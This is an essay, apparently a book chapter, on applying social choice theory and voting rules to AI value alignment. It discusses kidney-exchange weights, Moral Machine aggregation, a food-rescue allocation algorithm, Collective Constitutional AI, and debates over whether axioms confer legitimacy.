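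| Age | Drinking | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) commented in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that an earlier version of the study involved no voting. But the study meets the conditions of the theorem about reward learning, because people compared every pair of types equally often and each type has its own score. The scores therefore rank the eight types exactly as Borda count does.

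Noothigattu and colleagues had a stronger objection to treating the scores as a measure of benefit. Scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that a person would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time, not that saving the first is worth four times as much.

Freedman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by never choosing one patient over two. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach it. In five-year simulations, the standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of patients. But the adapted one matched patients of the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as those of the bottom-ranked type, and most of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal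 weights in the same order, the results hardly changed. The ranking therefore produced almost the whole effect, so a voting rule that ranked the types differently could have changed who received a kidney.

The researchers advise against using their weights in a real kidney exchange. Online workers may not represent the public, and patients, donors and medical staff should take part. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue more broadly that collecting individual preferences can hold back social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to participate. The kidney survey let people say which patient should come first, but not whether a health system should do more to find donors.

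### An averaged voter for driverless cars

The Moral Machine website shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups it should spare. Edmond Awad, who helped run the experiment, said its original purpose was purely descriptive, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). Noothigattu and colleagues, including Awad, used the answers to build a system that makes such decisions.

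They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and how many were elderly, pregnant or doctors. For each voter i they fitted a list of weights, βᵢ, so that the chance of choosing outcome x over outcome z is

$$P_i(x \succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

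Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. Running a million models would take too long in a car, so the researchers averaged the models' weights into a single list, β̄. When a dilemma arises, the system picks the outcome with the highest β̄·x.

They proved that this choice doesn't depend on the voting rule. If one such model describes the whole population, the option with the highest value wins or ties under every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Borda count, plurality and the Copeland rule qualify. With Borda count or Copeland, removing losing options doesn't change the winner.

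The theorem shows that voting rules agree for the averaged voter, but the averaging has already settled most of the conflict, and the theorem gives no assurance about the real voters. Suppose 60% of voters give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it −2. The average is −0.2, so the combined model avoids the feature. But if the voters' own models voted between two outcomes that differ by one unit of that feature, the outcome with more of it would win by 51% to 49%.

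In the Moral Machine data, averaging rarely changed the result. The averaged model chose the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. But this test assumes the individual models are correct, and 14 answers per voter are too few to determine the 23 weights in each model. In a simulation with only ten features, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept. They also question whether a car should consider features such as gender and profession at all. The website's designers had decided to include these features before anyone voted.

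### When an average ignores the minority

Baharav and colleagues studied what happens to minorities when one set of averaged weights makes thousands of decisions. Under their proportional standard, a group with 40% of the voters should agree with the system's ranking on at least 40% of pairs in the long run. They prove that the ordinary average can fail this standard completely. If 60% of voters have one set of weights and 40% have exactly the opposite, the average points in the same direction as the majority's weights, so the minority disagrees with the system's ranking on every pair.

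They propose averaging angles instead. Each voter's weights define a direction, and the angular mean is the direction that minimises the average squared angle to the voters' directions. If items are spread evenly in all directions, two sets of weights that are an angle of θ degrees apart agree on a share 1 − θ/180 of pairs. Suppose the two groups' directions are 170° apart:

| Method | Angle from the majority | Majority's agreement | Minority's agreement |
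|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 19° | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 68° | 62% | 43% |

The angular mean gives both groups at least their proportional share, and Baharav and colleagues prove that it always does so in the long run for items spread in this way. But the guarantee treats all pairs equally, so a minority could win its 40% on trivial choices and lose the ones it cares about most.

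### Votes on where food should go

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers and has volunteers drive it to organisations that feed people. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers spent a year building an algorithm with the people involved.

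The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Everyone except the staff had answered an email from the charity. All but one were white, and none were clients who ate the food. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate, and time since the last donation. They could also write their own scoring rules, and then choose whether those rules or a model learned from their comparisons represented them better. Ten of the 15 who made this choice picked the learned model. One participant preferred his written rules because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though the rules predicted his answers only 76% of the time, against 90% for the learned model.

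For each donation, every participant's model ranked the available organisations, and Borda count combined the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose Borda count partly because it is simple and partly because of a theorem about prediction errors. As Procaccia (2026), a co-author, summarised the theorem in a lecture, errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their true Borda scores are far enough apart. Swapping two neighbouring options in one person's ranking changes each option's score by only one point. Like the jury theorem, this result does not protect against a mistake that all the models share, such as one caused by leaving out an important feature.

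The votes were not equal. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and *WeBuildAI* used the average of the weights they suggested:

| Group | Share of votes | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Each staff member's model therefore had about five times the influence of a recipient organisation's. The participants gave staff more influence because staff know the whole operation. They did not use Borda count to decide this, and different participants might have decided differently.

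Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

| Measure | Staff decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
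| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so voting itself doesn't deserve credit for spreading donations more evenly. More impressively, the algorithm also sent food to poorer areas and shortened the journeys. But the researchers didn't test a simple formula written by the staff, or the same models under another voting rule. The simulation also couldn't check whether each organisation would have accepted the food.

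Participants said that including several groups made them trust the algorithm more and see it as fairer. Some thought better of the charity after learning how hard its decisions were. One volunteer trusted the charity less because she saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and access to food, though she still considered the algorithm fair. The participants had spent hours helping to build the system, so their reactions don't show how people who were only affected by its decisions would feel.

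The design left the final decision to a staff member, who would see the top 12 organisations and how each group had ranked them. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy it. The charity later adopted a ranking tool that grew out of work with Lee, described in *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* by its software provider, Food Rescue Hero. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't had a donation recently. The description mentions no models of individual stakeholders and no vote, so the charity appears to have kept the ranked suggestions and several of the factors, but not the voting. The tool also leaves out local data on food insecurity, because coverage is uneven across the country.

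### A constitution from public statements

A language model can give too many possible answers for people to vote on each one, but people can vote on the principles used to train it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this approach by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The researchers believe they were the first to fine-tune a language model on principles from the public.

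A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. In this study, they had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

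Polis places people on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and then divides them into clusters. It found two groups. Their reported sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than 1,002, so they are useful only as a rough guide to the proportions. The researchers then scored each statement s by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in the groups:

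$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose the groups contain 65% and 35% of the participants:

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall agreement | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statement A is more popular, but B scores higher because both groups support it equally. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was about 0.723, so every included statement had the estimated support of at least 72% of each group.

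*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles chosen by most participants govern. This oversimplifies the formula, since the larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one, but the objection holds for minorities that the clustering doesn't detect. If 5% of people, scattered across both groups, reject a statement, it can still score about 0.90. The formula also doesn't guarantee how changes in votes will affect the outcome. More agreement always raises a statement's score if the groups stay fixed, but the same votes determine the groups, so a changed vote can also move people between them.

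### From statements to a trained model

The threshold was 0.723 only because the researchers kept the top-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They matched that number mainly to reduce the risk that training would fail. Three of the researchers merged similar statements by hand, so they handled clones by judgment instead of with a clone-proof rule. The researchers then turned each statement into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

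All the principles had equal weight, and nobody voted on what the model should do when two of them conflict. This may partly explain why participants largely agreed. The median statement was about as polarising as one that splits people 87 to 13. But people can agree that an AI should be both helpful and harmless and still disagree about a request that forces it to choose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

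About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
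|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. Its answers to political questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, whereas the other model refused to answer. Raters also compared the models on harmlessness, and the models' ratings differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper's text and table contradict each other on whether a high rating is good, so it is unclear which model did better.

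This is good evidence that a developer can change the constitution without making the model less capable, but weaker evidence that public participation caused the reduction in bias. The constitutions also differed in how often they repeated ideas and how positively they were worded, and a researcher working alone could have made both changes. A third model, trained on principles that a few developers wrote in the style of the public constitution, would have helped separate these explanations.

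The experiment also didn't measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated this for constitutional AI. Without such a measure, participants whose statements were included in the constitution can't tell whether they had any effect. The food charity's design, by contrast, let participants see how each group's models had ranked every recommended organisation.

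### How much the rule mattered

The theory behind these systems covers different steps, and in each case it leaves an important decision to the designers:

| System | Method of combining judgments | What theorists have proved | What the designers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney priorities | Pooled Bradley-Terry fit | The order matches Borda count | Which patient types to compare |
| Driverless cars | Average of voters' weights | Common voting rules agree about the averaged voter | To average before voting |
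| Food donations | Weighted Borda count | Prediction errors seldom reverse a clear lead | Who takes part and which features count |
| Public constitution | Product of groups' agreement rates | No guarantee cited for the full procedure | The number of principles and their wording |

Of these, only the food algorithm's designers both held an explicit vote and chose the voting rule partly for a proved property. That property suited the task because learned models of voters always contain errors. It concerns accuracy, however, and is not one of the fairness axioms that dominate the debate about RLHF.

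Baharav and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether another rule would have made a difference. They applied five methods, including Borda count, the ordinary average and the angular mean, to the Moral Machine data, the food charity's data and a third real dataset. Every method easily gave each of the original voters a proportional share of agreement, because the voters' weights were similar. The methods' results differed sharply only when the researchers selected voters who disagreed more. The angular mean then did much better than the ordinary average, but the best results came from a rule that adjusts its rankings from one batch of decisions to the next, which no fixed set of weights can do.

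## Whether axioms make AI value choices legitimate

When people disagree about values, any decision rule will go against some of them. Suppose an AI model refuses a request because most raters thought it should, and a user in the minority asks why that vote should matter. A defender of social choice could reply that the rule satisfied the right axioms. Whether this is a good reply depends on what makes a decision legitimate.

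### Standing and acceptance

Theorists call a decision legitimate either when the people it binds have reason to accept it or when they do in fact accept it. A decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, because people may obey an unjust ruler out of habit or reject a fair election because they lost. The political scientists Patty and Penn treat legitimacy as a matter of obligation in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), where they ask why citizens "should" obey a decision and deliberately avoid the word "will".

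Conitzer and colleagues predict that more people will accept AI systems if those systems use social choice. An experiment could confirm that prediction without showing that anyone ought to accept them.

### The argument from axioms

The best case for a link between axioms and moral standing combines three features of a voting rule:

- **Anonymity:** swapping two raters' ballots never changes the result, so no rater can complain that the rule favoured someone else because of who they are.
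- **Unanimity:** the rule never overrides a preference that everyone shares, so whenever a rater would have preferred another answer, at least one other rater would not.
- **Publication:** anyone with the ballots can recalculate the result and confirm that the developer did not simply pick the answer it liked.

The argument is strong when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority vote is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets one extra vote break a tie, so anyone who accepts those conditions has to accept majority vote. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) cites a result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin for cases with more options. They found that when majorities still produce a clear winner, majority rule satisfies five desirable axioms, including unanimity, anonymity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

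The argument weakens when there is no clear winner. Among the 23 voters in the first example, Borda count chose C, instant runoff chose A and ranked pairs chose B. All three rules are anonymous, none can choose an answer when every voter prefers a particular alternative, and a developer could publish any of them. If the nine voters who ranked B first ask why C won under Borda count, the developer can cite equal treatment, respect for consensus and a public rule. But it could have given the same reasons for choosing B if it had used ranked pairs.

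### Riker and his critics

The political scientist William Riker thought this kind of result refuted a popular idea of democracy, which he called populism. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he defined populism as the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, says Riker's first argument against it was that Arrow's theorem shows there is no such thing as the general will. If the same ballots can elect three different winners under different voting rules, the outcome depends partly on which rule is used.

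Riker still valued elections because they let people remove officials. That defence gives AI developers little support, since users can't vote a developer out, although they can switch to another product.

The best-known reply to Riker is largely empirical. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie attacks the view that democracy is "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible". He examines every serious claim to have found a majority cycle in real politics and concludes that almost all are mistaken and none is morally troubling. Ingham (2013) describes this challenge to Riker's factual premise as the main line of response. Dowding finds Mackie's argument powerful against Riker's empirical claims but less convincing on why Riker was wrong in theory.

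Mackie's reply doesn't carry over easily to AI training. Even if cycles were rare, a developer would still have to explain its choice between majority rule and Borda count, which disagree in the colour example even though it has no cycle.

Patty and Penn think that Riker misread the theorems by expecting too much of the output of a vote, and that many of his critics were wrong to dismiss them as irrelevant. In the chapter *Social Choice Defended*, they argue that the axioms are desirable and apply to many real decisions. They conclude that governments have to give reasons because votes alone often fail to identify a best option. In the chapter *Legitimacy and Choice*, they write that such cases call for an explanation beyond the details of the aggregation.

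### Giving reasons for a choice

Patty and Penn offer a test for such explanations, which the legal scholar Nou summarises in *The Possible Dream*, a review of their book. Under this test, a legitimate decision comes with a justification that refers to a guiding principle and to the other options. Each step of the justification must be consistent with the principle and follow from earlier steps, and the justification must explain why some options were left out.

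With majority preference as the principle, a simple version of the test can justify any of the three answers for the 23 voters. To justify B, the developer could begin with C, replace it with B because 13 voters prefer B to C, and leave out A because 15 prefer C to A. To justify A, it could begin with B, replace it with A because 12 voters prefer A to B, and leave out C because 13 prefer B to C. A similar argument supports C. A fourth answer that lost to all three by majority vote would fail the test, because the developer could give no majority reason for leaving the others out. The test therefore rules out bad choices but doesn't settle which of the three should win.

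A larger gap is that the test applies only after someone has chosen the principle. *Social Choice and Legitimacy* deliberately sets aside how a principle arose and which axioms that process satisfied. In another chapter, *Theory and Method*, Patty and Penn add that their theory gives no guidance on what the principles should be. A developer whose principle was to please advertisers could pass the test by explaining every decision consistently. The theory supports the demand that developers give reasons, but it doesn't show that satisfying axioms gives them the right to decide.

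Nou points out that US courts make government agencies rely on the reasons they gave when they acted, not on better ones they thought of later. By that standard, most reward training would do badly. Developers adopted the Bradley-Terry loss because it worked, and theorists showed afterwards that it follows Borda count. Developers didn't know this result when they chose the loss, so it can't explain their choice to a rater who loses under the rule.

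### Choosing the axioms

People who agree that a rule should be fair may still disagree about which axioms make it fair. Patty and Penn begin their book with the US Supreme Court case *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004). All the justices agreed that severe gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to disadvantage a party) is incompatible with democratic principles. But the opinions and briefs in that case and an earlier one proposed six standards for identifying it, and none won a majority. Four justices concluded that courts could not decide such claims at all.

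Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) remark in *What's in an axiom?* that social choice theorists routinely use axioms but rarely reflect on their nature. Someone who thinks 51% of raters should prevail will want majority consistency, while someone who thinks the other 49% deserve a share of the answers will want proportionality, and no theorem can show which of them is right.

One proposal is to let people vote on the rule. A rule is self-selective if it would choose itself in such a vote. Suppose the five people in the colour example judge each rule only by the colour it would choose. Majority rule chooses blue and Borda count chooses red, so majority rule wins by three votes to two. With only two options, Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so Borda count would vote itself out. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves a general version of this. Where strict preferences always produce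 a clear majority winner, the only unanimous, neutral and anonymous rule that always survives such a vote is the one that picks that winner. (A neutral rule treats all options alike.)

This gives the two people who wanted red no new reason to accept blue, because the three who wanted blue have in effect voted for it twice.

When there is a cycle, a vote on which rule to use may not settle anything. Each of the 23 voters would rank the three rules in the same order as the answers those rules choose. Borda count, which chose C among the answers, would therefore choose Borda count among the rules, and instant runoff and ranked pairs would likewise choose themselves.

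People might choose more fairly if they didn't know which rule would help them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own beliefs and social position. A developer can come a little closer to this by fixing the rule before anyone sees the answers. People could still disagree about whether to protect the worst-off rater or raise the average.

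*Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein and Endriss, 2023) proposes finding, for each set of ballots, the most appealing set of axioms that allows only one decision, instead of using one voting rule in every situation. This makes the reason for each decision explicit, but someone still has to judge which axioms are most appealing.

It can also produce misleading reasons, as *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) shows. Suppose a developer has two requirements for a voting rule. The more important one is that the rule must choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, and the other is that the rule must be Borda count. In the colour example, blue wins because it is the Condorcet winner. Among the 23 voters there is no Condorcet winner, so the developer uses Borda count and announces C. Asked why, the developer says that the rule is Borda count. This is false, because Borda count would have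 chosen red in the colour example. The developer's actual rule is to choose the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. The developer can avoid it by specifying which results a given set of ballots allows, instead of which rule it must use. It could then truthfully say that C was the Borda winner on those ballots.

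### Equal votes and expertise

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) doubt the value of the anonymity axiom for AI, though it seems closer than any other axiom to democratic equality. A developer can satisfy it by ignoring everyone, because everyone is then treated alike. It also gives the same weight to someone whose job depends on a system and someone who will hardly notice it.

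They consider another axiom, participation, a first step towards giving people real influence. It requires that nobody get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Some familiar rules fail it, including instant runoff. Under that rule, A won among the 23 voters, nine of whom ranked the answers B, C, A. If four of those nine had not voted, B would have had only five first-place votes and been eliminated first. Its remaining supporters would have moved to C, which would have beaten A by 11 to 8, and the four non-voters would have got their second choice instead of their last.

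Giving accurate raters more weight makes sense on questions of fact, but a doctor's accuracy on drug interactions is much weaker evidence of good judgment about whether the model should discuss assisted dying.

But some value questions depend on facts that certain people know better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that if most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a model trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the groups most directly affected. Those raters are often better informed, and they may also have a stronger claim to protection.

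A developer could protect such groups without giving up anonymity. Suppose one rater in ten recognises a slur in an answer. The answer would pass a majority vote by nine to one, but a rule that blocks any answer a single rater objects to would stop it. That rule is anonymous because it doesn't matter who objects, but it also lets one oversensitive rater block harmless answers, and with enough raters nearly every answer would draw an objection. Giving extra weight to people with relevant experience avoids this problem, but then somebody has to decide whose experience is relevant.

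Bachmann and colleagues want the public to make that decision, for example through a deliberative council advised by experts. The people involved with the Pittsburgh food charity did something similar when they set the weights for its algorithm. People can then have an equal say in setting the weights, even if those weights give them an unequal say afterwards. Their agreement is a good reason to let anonymity yield to expertise. Without it, equal votes are the safer default for questions of value, because a developer that sets the weights itself can choose whose values win.

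### Public endorsement

An axiom describes how a rule turns ballots into a result. It does not cover who the raters are, which answers they compare or who picked the rule. Two developers could apply the same rule to the same ballots, one after winning approval for the rule in a public vote and the other without asking anybody. The rule would satisfy the same axioms in both cases, but only the first developer could claim that the public authorised the rule.

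This difference matters a great deal to Gabriel. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live, and even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else. Building that theory into powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it, and could lead to domination. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. Democratic processes could confer legitimacy because they show that people have actively endorsed the principles, which makes the principles binding in a way that good reasons alone do not.

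Gabriel thinks that public endorsement may matter little for weak AI systems, but that systems making decisions at a national or international scale may require it. None of the trials of public input described earlier provided endorsement on that scale. The Americans who voted on the public constitution, for example, had no authority from the wider public to decide for anyone else.

Seeking endorsement requires somebody to decide who votes, in what forum, and whether individuals or states are represented, which Gabriel acknowledges could start a regress. A majority can also endorse something terrible. Gabriel notes that past societies accepted serious injustices and that ours may be making similar mistakes, and thinks AI may need built-in limits on oppressive uses, even those with wide local support. Human rights are one possible basis for these limits, because people from many traditions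 support them for different reasons. But people who agree on a principle may still disagree about its meaning. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on five principles, including justice and privacy, but differed over how to interpret and apply them.

### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the deeper objection that adding up preferences is the wrong goal. They distinguish what raters say when asked, what would benefit them, and what they would judge best after considering everyone. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers may predict their enjoyment well, but they don't settle whether the chatbot should write the stories. If every user said yes, the unanimity axiom would also favour writing them, because the writers whose work the chatbot copies were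 not among the raters.

They also warn against treating a method of aggregation as a standard of what is right. A developer may use majority vote because it is easy to apply and usually accurate, without believing that the majority's answer is correct by definition. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than report what they personally want, so their labels are evidence about a standard that someone else has already chosen.

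They would instead align each kind of AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they suggest that developers should be able to justify these standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. An author could then veto the copying of their story, no matter how many users would enjoy the copy.

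Negotiating standards deals with people whom a vote leaves out or outnumbers, and agreeing on a few standards should be easier than agreeing on a ranking of every answer. If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, developers could follow standards that people would hypothetically agree to. That would bring back the problem Gabriel wanted to avoid, because a developer that decides what people would accept hasn't obtained anyone's endorsement. People who do negotiate will also need some way to decide when they can't all agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list social choice among the fields that could help with this, so they reject aggregate preferences as the goal of alignment without rejecting voting as a tool.

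### Control at every stage

Bachmann and colleagues accept that combining feedback at the end of training gives the public too little control. By then the developer has already decided to build the system, collected the data and chosen what to optimise. They want collective decisions at each stage, and they match the stages to problems that voting theorists have already studied:

| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
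|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Which tests a system must pass before release | Multiwinner voting for the tests, medians for the pass marks |
| Data | What mix of sources to use and what to exclude | Rules that divide a total into shares |
| Labelling | How to handle conflicting labels | Voting rules that return a label or a distribution |
| Architecture | Which designs are unacceptable, for example because of energy use | Vetoes in proportion to group size |
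| Alignment | Which principles to include in a constitution | Multiwinner voting |
| Use | Which information sources the system consults | Rules that divide a total into shares |

This is the most direct answer to the charge that social choice theorists ignore who authorised a system. Take their example of software that filters job applications. Suppose five groups would accept it only if the gap between men's and women's error rates were at most 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percentage points. The median sets the limit at 2 points, and no group can bring that limit closer to its own by exaggerating. But the groups that wanted limits of 0 and 1 points have not consented to a system with a 2-point gap. The median is a reasonable way to settle the disagreement only if those groups have some prior reason to accept a collective decision.

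Bachmann and colleagues also leave open who the stakeholders are, since this depends on the system. They treat the developer as separate from the stakeholders because the developer ultimately decides what the system does. They admit that developers can easily disregard public opinion on architecture by citing technical requirements. Their framework doesn't cover monitoring after release, so a person whom the filter wrongly rejects would still need somewhere to appeal.

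Their framework does give outsiders ways to check whether public input had any effect. They can compare a system's answers with and without that input. If everyone prefers the answers without it, something has gone wrong. They can also look at many decisions over time and check whether a group that makes up 20% of the stakeholders influenced about 20% of the decisions. Both checks concern the deployed system, not just the voting rule.

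### What losers accept

Experiments can test whether people accept decisions they dislike. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of increasing it among 181 online workers in the United States. The participants voted on three proposals: raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and putting domestic applicants first. Everyone then learned that each decision had gone against them.

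The researchers randomly varied two things. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some saw a display that placed other people along a scale of support for the proposal, and had to explore three profiles with recordings of those people describing their experiences. The four groups had 42 to 48 members each. The table gives the effect of the display on people who had not been interviewed, in standard deviations:

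| Outcome | Effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the decision was reached | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

The display increased trust about twice as much as it increased willingness to comply, and the evidence for the effect on compliance is weaker (p = 0.06). Among people who had been interviewed, it raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost.

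The interview is closer to what Conitzer and colleagues have in mind, since it let people contribute their views. It increased how heard participants felt by 0.51 standard deviations but had no significant effect on their trust or willingness to comply. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result does not support the idea that people will accept a decision more readily just because someone asked for their opinion.

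The experiment provides even less evidence about axioms, because every participant saw the outcome presented as a majority vote. In follow-up interviews, several participants on the losing side said that majority support was not a reason, and one complained that nobody had explained whether the policy would be good for business. Majority voting has its strongest justification, May's theorem, in this kind of yes-or-no decision, yet these participants wanted reasons about the policy itself.

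The study's design also shows that people can accept a decision that lacks moral standing. The researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance and selected the profiles in the display to match them. Someone who supported a higher minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but was reassured by hearing their own recording in the display. The display made people trust a decision that no real majority had made, and a developer could use a similar display to win acceptance for a decision it had made alone.

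To test the buy-in claim directly, researchers could randomly assign real decisions to different voting rules, explain the rule to some of the losers, and record who complied. The surveys of participatory budgeting in Aarau at least compared two rules, unlike Fulay and colleagues' experiment.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Satisfying axioms is not enough to make a value choice legitimate. Suppose a developer hires 40 people who share its outlook, chooses the answers they compare, applies ranked pairs, and publishes the ballots and code. The rule is anonymous, respects unanimity and is independent of clones, and anyone can check the result. But a user who shares none of the raters' values still has no reason to treat their verdict as binding.

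A procedure can also be legitimate without satisfying all the usual axioms. Suppose the people who use a medical chatbot vote to let a panel of doctors decide how it answers questions about drug safety. The panel publishes its reasons, hears appeals, and stays in office only as long as the users want it. This arrangement violates anonymity but has a much better claim to legitimacy than the 40 raters do. Unanimity is harder to give up. But Sen's theorem shows that it can conflict with individual rights, and a developer may reasonably put the rights first.

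Axioms are most useful once people with the authority to decide have said what they want. If the public votes for a model that gives every sizeable group its fair share of influence, someone must define "sizeable group" and "fair share" before anyone can check whether the developer has complied. A proportionality axiom can supply those definitions. Theorems can also show people before they vote that two promises conflict. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows a conflict between promising a consistent ranking and promising a majority decision on every pair.
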